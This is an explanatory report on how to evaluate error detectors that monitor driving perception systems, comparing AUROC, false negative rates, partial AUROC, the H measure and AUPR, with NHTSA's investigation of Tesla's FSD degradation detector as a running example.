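# Using AUROC and the false negative rate together to evaluate error detectors for driving perception

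## What an error detector does and how its mistakes are counted

An error detector is a model that runs alongside an automated vehicle's perception system and continually estimates whether that system has just made a mistake. The perception system turns camera images and lidar sweeps (distance measurements made with laser pulses) into a list of the vehicles, people and other objects around the car. Sometimes this list is wrong. It may omit a pedestrian, for example, or include a car that does not exist. Nothing corrects the list while the car is driving, so the error detector has to infer the mistake from indirect signs and raise an alarm early enough for somebody to act. Error detectors are also called introspection models or monitors in the driving literature.

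Researchers mostly compare error detectors by two numbers. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks mistaken outputs above correct ones, and the false negative rate is the share of mistakes the detector does not flag. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a high false negative rate.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

A component of roughly this kind is at the centre of a US defect investigation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that drives the car while the person at the wheel must supervise it and step in when it fails. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's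 *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). At that stage, the agency described the problem as a failure of FSD's engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the second and more thorough stage of an investigation. The estimated number of vehicles rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, and NHTSA described the problem more narrowly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) places the alleged defect in the "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is impaired and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system after mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

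By then the agency had listed nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again missed the impairment or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

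Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla found in its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

These figures support only a suspicion. They can't give a false negative rate, because that requires a count of all the occasions on which an alarm was due. NHTSA knows of the nine cases because they ended in crashes. The list leaves out drives on which the cameras degraded without an alert but no crash followed, and drives on which the alert worked. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

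The agency has since asked Tesla for better data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The investigation appears to have stayed open through the autumn. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article about a crash on 13 October 2026, lists the March upgrade but doesn't list a closure of the investigation or a recall resulting from it.

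As NHTSA describes it, Tesla's degradation detector looks for conditions in which perception tends to fail. The error detectors in the research literature estimate whether the perception output itself is wrong. The two tasks overlap but are not the same, since a camera facing low sun may still produce a correct list of objects, and a camera in perfect light may produce a wrong one.

### From the camera to the response

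Three components work in sequence. The first is the object detector, the perception model being monitored. It takes a frame (one camera image or one lidar sweep) and returns a set of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence value.

The error detector comes second. For every frame, it computes a score that is higher when an error is more likely. It raises an alarm if the score is at or above a threshold that an engineer set in advance.

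The alarm then triggers a response. In a vehicle with a driver, this is usually a takeover request, which uses a light, sound or vibration to prompt the driver to take control. A vehicle that cannot rely on a driver has to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside.

The last step can fail even when the first two work. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert to the driver and the disengagement. A frame-by-frame count of alarms records neither the form of the alert nor these intervals. If the error detector raises no alarm for two seconds and then raises one on the last frame before impact, that frame counts as a success. A low false negative rate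 is therefore necessary for a useful warning, but not sufficient.

The true list of objects is not available on the road, so an error detector must rely on other evidence. Designers have four main sources, and many systems combine them.

- The input image. Glare, fog, blur or a scene unlike the training data all make errors more likely. This evidence is available before the object detector has produced anything, but a clear image of an ordinary street can still lead to a missed pedestrian.
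- Internal activations, meaning the intermediate numbers that the object detector computes on the way from image to boxes. They may hold traces of an object that never reached the output. An error detector that reads them depends on one particular network, and a new version of that network usually calls for retraining.
- Output confidence. This costs almost nothing to read. Unfortunately, neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, and an object that the network missed altogether has no box and hence no confidence value to inspect (though weak candidates that the network discarded may help).
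- Disagreement between sensors. If the lidar registers a solid object twenty metres ahead and the camera-based object detector reports an empty road, one of them is wrong, and an alarm doesn't need to settle which. The method fails when both sensors miss the same object. A car that relies on cameras alone, like the Teslas in the investigation, has no radar or lidar reading to compare.

### Two models, two kinds of false negative

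The term "false negative" is ambiguous in this field because it applies to both models. An object detector produces a false negative when it overlooks an object, such as a pedestrian. An error detector produces one when it raises no alarm on a frame where the object detector was wrong. This report uses "missed error" for the error detector's false negatives, and "false negative rate" always refers to the error detector.

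Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the object detector misses her, which is a false negative. If the error detector raises an alarm, it has correctly detected the error. If it doesn't, both models have failed on the same frame, and the vehicle continues as if the road were clear.

An object detector can also produce a false positive, such as reporting a pedestrian where there is only a shadow, which can cause needless hard braking. If this false positive makes the output count as wrong and the error detector raises no alarm, the error detector has a false negative.

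Engineers also score the two models in different units. They score an object detector on each object and, in most of the work discussed here, an error detector on each frame. Suppose a frame contains twelve parked cars and one pedestrian, and the object detector finds all the cars but misses the pedestrian. It has found twelve of the thirteen objects, or 92%. The same frame may count as an error frame, on which the error detector should raise an alarm, depending on the rule the evaluators chose for calling an output wrong.

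### Four outcomes on 1,000 frames

With such a rule, every frame is either an error frame or an error-free frame, and the error detector either raises an alarm or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. The table below shows invented counts of each outcome for 1,000 frames at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Alarm (score 0.5 or higher) | No alarm (score below 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error frames | 70 caught errors (true positives) | 30 missed errors (false negatives) | 100 |
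| Error-free frames | 90 false alarms (false positives) | 810 frames correctly left alone (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures at a fixed threshold come from these four cells.

- The base rate is the share of all frames that are error frames: 100 / 1,000, or 10%. It describes the object detector and the driving conditions, and the error detector has no influence on it.
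- The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of missed errors divided by all error frames: 30 / 100, or 30%. Many papers report its complement, the share of errors caught, under the names recall, sensitivity or true positive rate. Here that is 70%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false alarms divided by all error-free frames: 90 / 900, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are justified: 70 / 160, or about 44%. More than half of the alarms in this example are false even though the FPR is only 10%, because error-free frames outnumber error frames nine to one.
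- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it comes to about 0.54.

The list leaves out plain accuracy, the share of frames that the error detector gets right, because a detector can score well on it without catching any errors. The detector in this example has an accuracy of 88%, but one that never raised an alarm would reach 90%.

In this report, the error frame is always the positive class, so a missed error is a false negative. Some papers treat a correct output as the positive case instead, which makes a missed error a false positive. Readers need to check which convention each paper uses before comparing FPRs from different papers.

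In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA also asked for the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", together with the classification threshold and the dates of and reasons for any adjustments. It also asked how many examples in the training, validation and test data represent the conditions of the known crashes (fog, glare and airborne dust). These numbers matter because a low FNR on a test set with hardly any fog would give very little evidence about the FNR in fog.

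### Moving the threshold

The table holds for only one threshold. Suppose the engineer lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, so that lower scores also raise an alarm. The detector might now catch 90 of the 100 errors and give 270 false alarms, which cuts the FNR from 30% to 10% but triples the FPR to 30%. At a threshold of 0.8, it might miss 60 errors and give only 18 false alarms, for an FNR of 60% and an FPR of 2%. The model and its scores are the same at all three thresholds. Each pair of FPR and FNR is called an operating point.

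Manufacturers have reason to reduce false alarms, which annoy drivers and can cause needless braking, itself a hazard. The simplest way is to raise the threshold, but the detector then misses more errors. NHTSA evidently recognizes this trade-off. It asked Tesla to describe the technique used in every FSD update since 1 April 2023 that was meant to reduce false positive detections and the associated braking in poor visibility, and it gave threshold tuning as an example. For each update, it also asked for the four validation counts and any trade-off Tesla had observed, such as a change in the false negative rate. It separately asked about the threshold on the confidence value that triggers each alert to the driver.

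To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of errors caught (1 − FNR) against the FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error frame scores higher than a randomly chosen error-free frame, with ties counting half.

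For the invented detector, the area under straight lines joining the three operating points and the two corners of the plot is about 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The area is the same whether the detector runs at the operating point that misses 10 errors in 100 or the one that misses 60.

### Where the test frames come from

Counting any of these outcomes requires frames for which somebody knows the right answer. Published studies of error detectors mostly take them from public driving datasets, in which human annotators have marked the objects. Three of these recur in the literature:

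- KITTI, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago released in 2012, contains camera and lidar recordings from in and around Karlsruhe, mostly in daylight and fair weather.
- BDD100K, from the University of California, Berkeley, consists of 100,000 dashboard-camera clips of about 40 seconds each from the United States, by day and night and in varied weather.
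- nuScenes, from the company nuTonomy (now Motional), has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, five radars and a lidar on the car.

The annotations in these datasets mark cars and pedestrians, not errors. To obtain error frames, researchers run an object detector of their choice over the recordings, compare its boxes with the human ones and apply their rule for what counts as an error. The base rate in a published test therefore depends on the dataset, the object detector and the rule. A stronger object detector run on the same KITTI images produces fewer error frames, and often different ones, so an error detector that worked well with the weaker object detector may miss the stronger one's mistakes.

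## What AUROC and the false negative rate each measure and ignore

### Counting pairs

Nine frames are enough to work out an AUROC by hand. Suppose an error detector gives them these scores:

- error frames: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3
- error-free frames: 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1

Pairing each error frame with each error-free frame gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. A pair counts 1 if the error frame has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. The error frames at 0.9 and 0.8 score above all five error-free frames, the error frame at 0.6 scores above four, and the error frame at 0.3 scores above two. The total is 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 16 out of 20, so the AUROC is 0.80. If the error frame at 0.6 had scored 0.5, it would have tied with an error-free frame, and the AUROC would have been 15.5 / 20, or 0.775.

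AUROC is also the average share of errors caught when every false positive rate is treated as equally likely (Hand, 2009, *Measuring classifier performance*). The nine frames show why the two interpretations agree. As the threshold falls, each error-free frame it passes becomes a false alarm and adds 20 percentage points to the FPR. Over that stretch of the ROC curve, the share of errors caught is the share of error frames that score above that error-free frame.

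| Error-free frame | Error frames scoring higher | Share of errors caught | Stretch of the FPR axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 to 20% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 20 to 40% |
| 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 40 to 60% |
| 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 60 to 80% |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 80 to 100% |

The five percentages average 80%. The second column contains the same 16 correctly ordered pairs as before, now grouped by error-free frame (2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4).

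1 − AUROC equals the false negative rate (FNR) averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 misses 20% of errors on average over that range. However, a vehicle runs at one threshold, and the detector's FNR there can be far from the average.

### What can change without changing AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all nine scores, for example, changes their values but not their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.80. But the alarms change if the engineer keeps the threshold at 0.5. With the original scores, the detector catches three of the four errors and raises two false alarms, for an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 40%. With the squared scores, it catches two errors and raises no false alarms (the error-free frame at 0.7 drops to 0.49), for an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 0%.

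A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an error. Engineers who want scores with that meaning have to calibrate them, often by temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, notes that this improves calibration but leaves the ranking as it was, and so doesn't help to detect errors. (Strictly, that holds for two classes. With more, a few frames can swap places.)

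AUROC and the FNR also do not depend on the base rate of errors. If the test set contained ten copies of each error-free frame, 160 of the 200 pairs would be in the right order, so the AUROC would still be 0.80. The FNR and FPR at any threshold would also stay the same. But precision, the share of alarms that are justified, would fall from 60% to 13% at a threshold of 0.5, because the three caught errors would come with 20 false alarms instead of two.

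This independence is useful for comparing results from test sets with different shares of errors, but only if the frames within each class are similar across the test sets, which is rarely true in practice. Moving from daytime to night-time recordings raises the number of error frames and also introduces different kinds of errors. These may be easier or harder to detect, so AUROC can change.

AUROC also does not depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the nine-frame detector would raise no alarms on these frames, so its FNR would be 100%, but its AUROC would still be 0.80.

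### Partial AUROC

AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates (FPRs), and half of that range lies above 50%. For a camera that records ten frames a second, an FPR of 50% means about five false alarms per second while the object detector is working properly. Drivers would not tolerate that, and a vehicle could not brake that often. Even an FPR of 1% means one false alarm every ten seconds on average, although the alarms would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. The range from 0 to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

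Partial AUROC restricts the average to the false positive rates that the vehicle could tolerate. For an upper limit *a*,

partial AUROC = (area under the ROC curve between FPR 0 and FPR *a*) / *a*.

With a limit of 20%, the nine-frame detector has a partial AUROC of 0.50 (the first row of the table). With a limit of 40%, it has (0.50 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. Counting pairs gives the same result if only the highest-scoring error-free frames are included. For the 40% limit, these are the frames at 0.7 and 0.5, and five of their eight pairs are in the right order.

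Some papers report the area without dividing by *a*, so a perfect detector scores *a* instead of 1. With the division, guessing scores *a*/2 instead of the 0.5 it scores on the full AUROC, because it catches errors at the same rate as it raises false alarms. For a limit of 20%, guessing scores 0.10, so a partial AUROC of 0.50 is well above chance.

Averaging over a restricted range is an old idea, and Hand cites work on it by McClish (1989) and by Dodd and Pepe (2003). Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, make a similar case for risk-coverage curves, which plot the error rate among accepted outputs against the share accepted. Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, suggest how much the range can matter. Over the full curve, the excess area was 25.3 for the classifier ViT and 42.1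 for the classifier ConvNext, where lower is better. Over the part of the curve that they consider relevant, the areas were 6.45 for ViT and 6.38 for ConvNext.

A partial AUROC requires choosing and defending a limit on the false positive rate, and results from papers with different limits are hard to compare. It also uses less data. In a test with 900 error-free frames and a limit of 1%, only the nine highest-scoring error-free frames affect the result, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot.

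### Why the false negative rate needs a second number

The FNR is calculated only from frames with errors, so a detector's false alarms on error-free frames don't affect it. A detector that raises an alarm on every frame has an FNR of 0, and one that raises alarms at random on 95% of frames has an FNR of about 5%, even though it uses no information about the road.

The nine frames show a milder version of the same gap. At a threshold of 0.6, the FNR is 25% and the FPR is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 leaves the FNR at 25% but raises the FPR to 40%. Someone who saw only the FNR could not tell that the number of false alarms had doubled.

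Like AUROC, the FNR doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't give the number of missed errors. An FNR of 30% means 30 missed errors per 1,000 frames if the object detector fails on 10% of frames, and 3 if it fails on 1%.

To make FNRs comparable, evaluators hold one of the two error rates fixed and report the other. There are two ways to do this:

- *FNR at a set FPR.* The evaluator picks the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit, such as 5% of error-free frames, and reports the share of errors missed there. This suits a developer who knows how many false alarms the vehicle can tolerate.
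- *FPR at a set FNR.* The evaluator picks the highest threshold that keeps missed errors within a limit, such as 5% of error frames, and reports the share of error-free frames that raise an alarm. This suits a developer who has to meet a target for missed errors and wants to know what it costs in false alarms.

On the nine frames, the FNR at an FPR of 20% is 25%. The FPR at an FNR of 0 is 60%, because catching the last error requires lowering the threshold to 0.3, and three error-free frames score above that. The always-on detector can't meet any FPR limit below 100%, and its FPR at an FNR of 0 is 100%. If either rate is limited to 5%, random guessing gives 95% for the other.

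The two measures describe different parts of the ROC curve. FNR at an FPR of 5% depends on the far left, where the threshold is high and false alarms are rare, while FPR at an FNR of 5% depends on the top, where the threshold is low enough to catch nearly all errors. A detector that easily recognises most errors but can't distinguish a tenth of them from correct outputs can have a low FNR on the first measure and a very high FPR on the second.

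### Two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

Papers on detecting neural network errors commonly report "FPR at 95% TPR", or FPR95. TPR is the true positive rate, the share of positives that the detector identifies as positive. The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class the author treats as positive.

| Positive class | What a TPR of 95% means | What the FPR then measures | Name with errors as positives |
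|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 95% of correct outputs pass without an alarm | Share of errors that pass without an alarm | FNR at an FPR of 5% |
| Errors | 95% of errors raise an alarm | Share of correct outputs that raise an alarm | FPR at an FNR of 5% |

Corbière treats correct predictions as the positive class, so an input counts as a predicted success if its confidence is at or above the threshold. FPR at 95% TPR in his thesis is therefore a rate of missed errors. A reader who assumes that errors are the positive class will mistake it for a rate of false alarms.

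The difference is large. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) presents a training method meant to make an image classifier's confidence a better indicator of whether its answer is right. In a test on ImageNet, the simplest baseline, which uses the classifier's highest class probability as its confidence, had an AUROC of 86.18% and an FPR95 of 63.95%. The classifier was right on 76.13% of the images, or about 761 out of every 1,000, and wrong on the other 239.

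If correct predictions are the positive class, the baseline rejects 38 of the 761 correct predictions and accepts 153 of the 239 errors. If errors are the positive class, it accepts only 12 errors but rejects 487 correct predictions. The paper expands the abbreviation FPR95 in its list of metrics but doesn't name the positive class there. Its decision rule, which accepts a prediction when the confidence is high enough, suggests that correct predictions are the positive class.

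AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every correctly ranked pair correctly ranked. This may be one reason authors don't always state which convention they use. Readers who need the FNR then have to work out the convention from the decision rule or the code.

### The case for comparing rankings

Many researchers report AUROC even though it leaves out the threshold and averages over useless settings. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using it to measure classifiers, about half of all papers with ROC curves. A reasonable argument for using it is that a detector's design fixes how it ranks frames, while whoever installs the detector can set the threshold later. People who compare designs should therefore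 compare rankings, and AUROC does so in one number that requires no choices from the user.

The design fixes the ranking for a given set of errors, but some methods change that set. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that a method which alters the monitored classifier, for instance through a different training loss, also alters which predictions are wrong. Methods are then evaluated on different sets of errors. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect and so gain a higher AUROC.

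A detector's AUROC can rise even when the classifier makes more errors. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on 100 errors, and a change to the classifier then causes 100 more errors, each so blatant that the detector scores it above 99% of the correct outputs. If nothing else changes, the AUROC over all 200 errors is the average of 0.80 and 0.99, or about 0.90.

The remedy is to compare error detectors on the same, unaltered object detector. This is easy for an error detector that only reads the object detector's inputs, activations or outputs, and harder for one that needs to retrain the object detector. Jaeger and colleagues recommend a risk-coverage measure, which also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. They consider it an improvement to report accuracy alongside AUROC, but say this leaves readers to decide how to weigh the two. When they compared methods from several research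 fields under their own protocol, the best overall was a simple baseline, the classifier's highest class probability.

The premise also has a mathematical exception. Hand explains that if the ROC curve has a dent, an engineer can do better than the curve by choosing at random between the thresholds on either side of the dent. A twelve-case example in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) has an AUROC of 0.75, which rises to 0.84 when the dents are filled in this way. In small samples, though, many dents are due to chance, and an alarm that depends on a random choice would be hard to defend after a crash.

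Developers adjust thresholds after training, and NHTSA assumed as much in its questions to Tesla about threshold tuning. Hand and Anagnostopoulos give the example of a medical test used in several clinics, each of which may need a different threshold. A university group that publishes an error detector is in the same position, since it doesn't know which vehicle will use the detector or how that vehicle will respond to an alarm.

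But being able to choose a threshold later doesn't ensure that a good one exists. If the nine-frame detector has to keep its FPR at or below 20%, it misses at least one error in four, whatever threshold the developer chooses. The range of possible thresholds is also usually limited, since a developer who can't name the final threshold can usually rule out an FPR of 50%. Hand and Anagnostopoulos write that once the threshold is known, evaluators should use measures based on the counts of correct and incorrect classifications, which include the FNR and FPR. When only a range is known, partial AUROC is the obvious compromise.

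Comparing detectors' rankings by AUROC loses information because it reduces each ranking to one number. Two ROC curves often cross, so that each detector is better over part of the range. Hand expects this to be common because developers tend to improve a classifier in small steps and then compare nearly identical versions. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

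Published tables include cases where AUROC and FPR95 rank two methods in opposite orders. In the ImageNet test from *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*, the new method raised AUROC from 86.18% to 87.11% but also raised FPR95 from 63.95% to 64.93% (lower is better under either convention). Both differences are small, and the new method also changed the classifier slightly, raising its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

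In early research, AUROC is defensible because choosing any single operating point is also arbitrary, and an average is less sensitive to a few odd frames. This defense weakens as the vehicle and its response to an alarm become known, because the application then determines the operating point. Jaeger and colleagues want one standard score for research, but they also accept that single working points may be appropriate for some uses.

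### What AUROC assumes about costs

The most serious criticism of AUROC is that it judges each detector by a different standard. Hand made this criticism in 2009, starting from the losses caused by the two kinds of mistake. If a missed error causes nine times the loss of a false alarm, the expected loss is lowest when the detector raises an alarm whenever the probability of an error is at least 10%. Each loss ratio thus has its own best threshold. Developers rarely know the exact ratio, but they may know which ratios they consider plausible. They could compute the loss at the best threshold for every ratio and average the results, giving more weight to the more plausible ratios.

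Hand showed that AUROC is such an average in disguise. The weights that produce it come from the distribution of the detector's own scores across all frames. With those weights and a base rate of π, the average loss is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

The weights differ between detectors because each detector distributes its scores differently. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two detectors give accurate probabilities of an error. Detector A puts 90% of frames near a probability of 5% and the rest near 55%. Detector B puts 80% of frames near 2% and the rest near 42%. The AUROC of A then gives about 90% of the weight to a situation where a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The AUROC of B gives 80% of the weight to a situation where it is 49 times as bad. But both detectors would run in the same car, and missing a pedestrian does the same harm whichever detector is used. Hand compares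 this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers without converting them.

His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector. By default, the weights peak where a miss and a false alarm are equally serious, which is a poor fit for driving. For problems in which a miss is worse, he suggests weights that peak where it is three times as serious as a false alarm. That ratio still looks low when the missed error may involve a pedestrian, but developers can supply their own weights. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) describe the H measure as widely adopted and answer users' questions about its weights and coherence.

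Flach and colleagues answered the original criticism two years after it appeared. They accept Hand's derivation but reject its assumption that the user always picks the best threshold for the costs. Users may not know how to find that threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best on new data. They also stress that the criticism does not apply to AUROC as a measure of ranking, since the chance of ordering a random pair correctly means the same for every detector.

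In their own derivation they choose the threshold without regard to costs, by drawing a frame at random and using its score. They treat every relative weight of missed errors against false alarms as equally likely. The expected loss then becomes, for large samples,

(1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4.

This expression contains no weights that vary between detectors, so AUROC is coherent after all. A perfect ranking still has a loss of 1/4 because a randomly chosen threshold is often bad.

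The nine frames can be used to check the formula. A threshold can go above all the scores, between any two neighbours, or below them all, which gives ten positions. At each position, the loss with equally likely weights is the mean of the FNR and the FPR. From the highest threshold to the lowest, the losses are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.35, 0.225, 0.325, 0.425, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their average is 0.365, which matches the result of the small-sample formula in Flach and colleagues for nine frames and an AUROC of 0.80. An engineer who weighted the two error rates equally and chose the threshold with the lowest loss would have a loss of 0.225.

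The reply defends AUROC by assuming that the user sets the threshold at random. Flach and colleagues have a point that thresholds in practice are not optimal, but a manufacturer that tunes a warning system over several software versions is much closer to choosing a good threshold than to choosing one at random.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos later restated the criticism without costs. They averaged the share of correct classifications over possible thresholds, where each threshold is a probability. They argue that a threshold such as 90% should be considered equally likely for every classifier, and that AUROC violates this. They also found a setting in which AUROC is coherent. A bank's fraud team, for example, may be able to investigate only a fixed share of transactions, so the threshold has to adapt to each classifier's scores. If the share is still unknown and every value from 0 to 100% is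 equally likely, AUROC compares classifiers consistently, but they call that assumption "seldom if ever appropriate".

Using the score of a randomly drawn frame as the threshold makes every share of frames with alarms equally likely, which is the assumption behind the fraud example. The two camps largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone should average over thresholds drawn this way. For an error detector in a car, it seems clear that one shouldn't. The average gives as much weight to alarms on 85 to 90% of frames as to alarms on 0 to 5%, and no developer believes that both are equally likely to be used.

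In a later paper, the same three critics of Hand offer a more practical rule, which is to choose thresholds by a method that fits what is known about the conditions of use and then compare the expected losses (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012). If a manufacturer knows only the highest FPR that drivers will accept, this rule supports using the FNR at that FPR.

### Precision-recall curves when errors are rare

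Another criticism of AUROC concerns class imbalance. Perception systems are right on most frames, so errors are usually the minority class. Corbière writes that this may be a problem for AUROC, because the score will be close to 100% and ranking an error wrongly will affect it less. Like many researchers, he therefore also uses the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (the share of errors caught) as the threshold changes. The area under this curve is called AUPR.

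The complaint is mistaken if taken literally, because AUROC does not depend on the class proportions. Hand states this as a general result, and copying the error-free frames ten times left the nine-frame detector's AUROC at 0.80. Ao and colleagues relay a stronger version of the complaint from other work, that AUROC and AUPR both assume equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, but the pair count used to compute AUROC does not require equal numbers.

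AUROC treats false alarms as a share of the error-free frames, so even a small share can mean many false alarms when there are many such frames. Suppose ten error-free frames score above a certain error frame. They make up 20% of the error-free frames in a test that has 50, but only 0.2% in a test that has 5,000. In both tests, a threshold just low enough to catch the error also gives the driver ten false alarms.

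Precision depends on the base rate of errors. The hypothetical detector with an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 10% had a precision of 44% at a base rate of 10%. At a base rate of 1%, its precision falls to under 7%, or about 14 false alarms for every correct one. A driver who gets that many false alarms will probably learn to ignore the warning.

AUPR depends on the proportion of frames that contain errors, even when the ranking stays the same. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each error frame's score. For the nine frames, this gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4, or 0.83. With ten copies of every error-free frame, the ranking is unchanged, but AUPR falls to (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/13 + 4/34) / 4, or 0.59.

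That sensitivity makes AUPR a bad way to compare results across test sets. Random guessing has an AUPR roughly equal to the base rate, so a value of 0.59 is excellent when 1% of frames are errors and poor when half are. A better object detector also lowers its error detector's AUPR by making fewer mistakes, even if the remaining ones are just as easy to spot.

AUPR also depends on which outcome counts as positive. Corbière distinguishes AUPR-Success, with correct predictions as positives, from AUPR-Error, with errors as positives. The two can differ widely even for one detector on one test set. In one experiment from *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*, the classifier was right on 72% of its familiar test images, and the detector scored 93.56% on AUPR-Success and 68.70% on AUPR-Error. Guessing would have scored about 72% and 28%.

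In a harder test from the same experiment, half the images were of a kind the classifier had never learned, and all of these counted as errors. That raised the base rate from 28% to about 64%. AUPR-Error rose from 68.70% to 92.86%, while AUROC rose only from 85.58% to 88.92%. Some of the improvement may be real, since the unfamiliar images could have been easier to flag, but the higher base rate alone would have raised AUPR-Error.

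For an error detector in a vehicle, precision is most informative when measured at the chosen threshold and at the base rate of errors expected on the road. AUPR instead averages precision over all recall levels, including those at which the detector misses nine errors out of ten. A detector can therefore have a high AUPR and still have a high FNR at the chosen threshold, much as it can with a high AUROC.

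## How a high AUROC and a high false negative rate occur together

### How far apart the two numbers can be

A detector can have both a high AUROC and a high FNR, but the two measures are not completely independent. Suppose a detector's ROC curve passes through an operating point with an FPR of *f* and an FNR of *m*, where it catches a share 1 − *m* of the errors. An ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises, so its height is at most 1 − *m* to the left of that point and at least 1 − *m* to the right.

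The area is smallest if the curve stays at 0 up to the point and at 1 − *m* after it. Only the right-hand part, which is 1 − *f* wide, then contributes, and the area is (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*). The area is largest if the curve jumps to 1 − *m* at the very start and to 1 just after the point. It is then *f*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*), which simplifies to 1 − *f·m*. So

(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − *f·m*.

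Sameni (2025) derives the same limits in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*. In his example, a classifier that catches 80% of positives at an FPR of 25% can have an AUROC anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95. For the invented detector with an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 10%, the range is 0.63 to 0.97.

The upper limit can also be solved for the FNR:

*m* ≤ (1 − AUROC) / *f*.

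With an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.10 / 0.10 = 1, so the limit allows any false negative rate, and a smaller FPR makes it even looser. If a vehicle can tolerate false alarms on at most 10% of error-free frames, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can therefore miss every error.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can miss every error at a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%, but only if its ROC curve is extreme. A tenth of the error-free frames would have to score above every error frame, and every error frame would have to score above the other nine tenths. The detector would then catch no errors up to an FPR of 10% and all of them beyond it. A real detector is unlikely to behave like this, and an engineer could raise the low section of such a curve.

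Excluding curves with dents narrows the range of possible FNRs only to between 15% and 75% at an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR of 5%. The FNR is highest when the curve rises in a straight line from the origin and reaches 100% of errors at an FPR of 20%. The triangle above this line has an area of ½ × 0.20 × 1 = 0.10, so the AUROC is 0.90, but the detector catches only 25% of errors at an FPR of 5%. The FNR is lowest when the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the operating point. The area under this curve is 1 − (*f* + *m*) / 2, where *f* is the FPR and *m* is the FNR. With *f* at 5%, the area is 0.90 when *m* is 15%.

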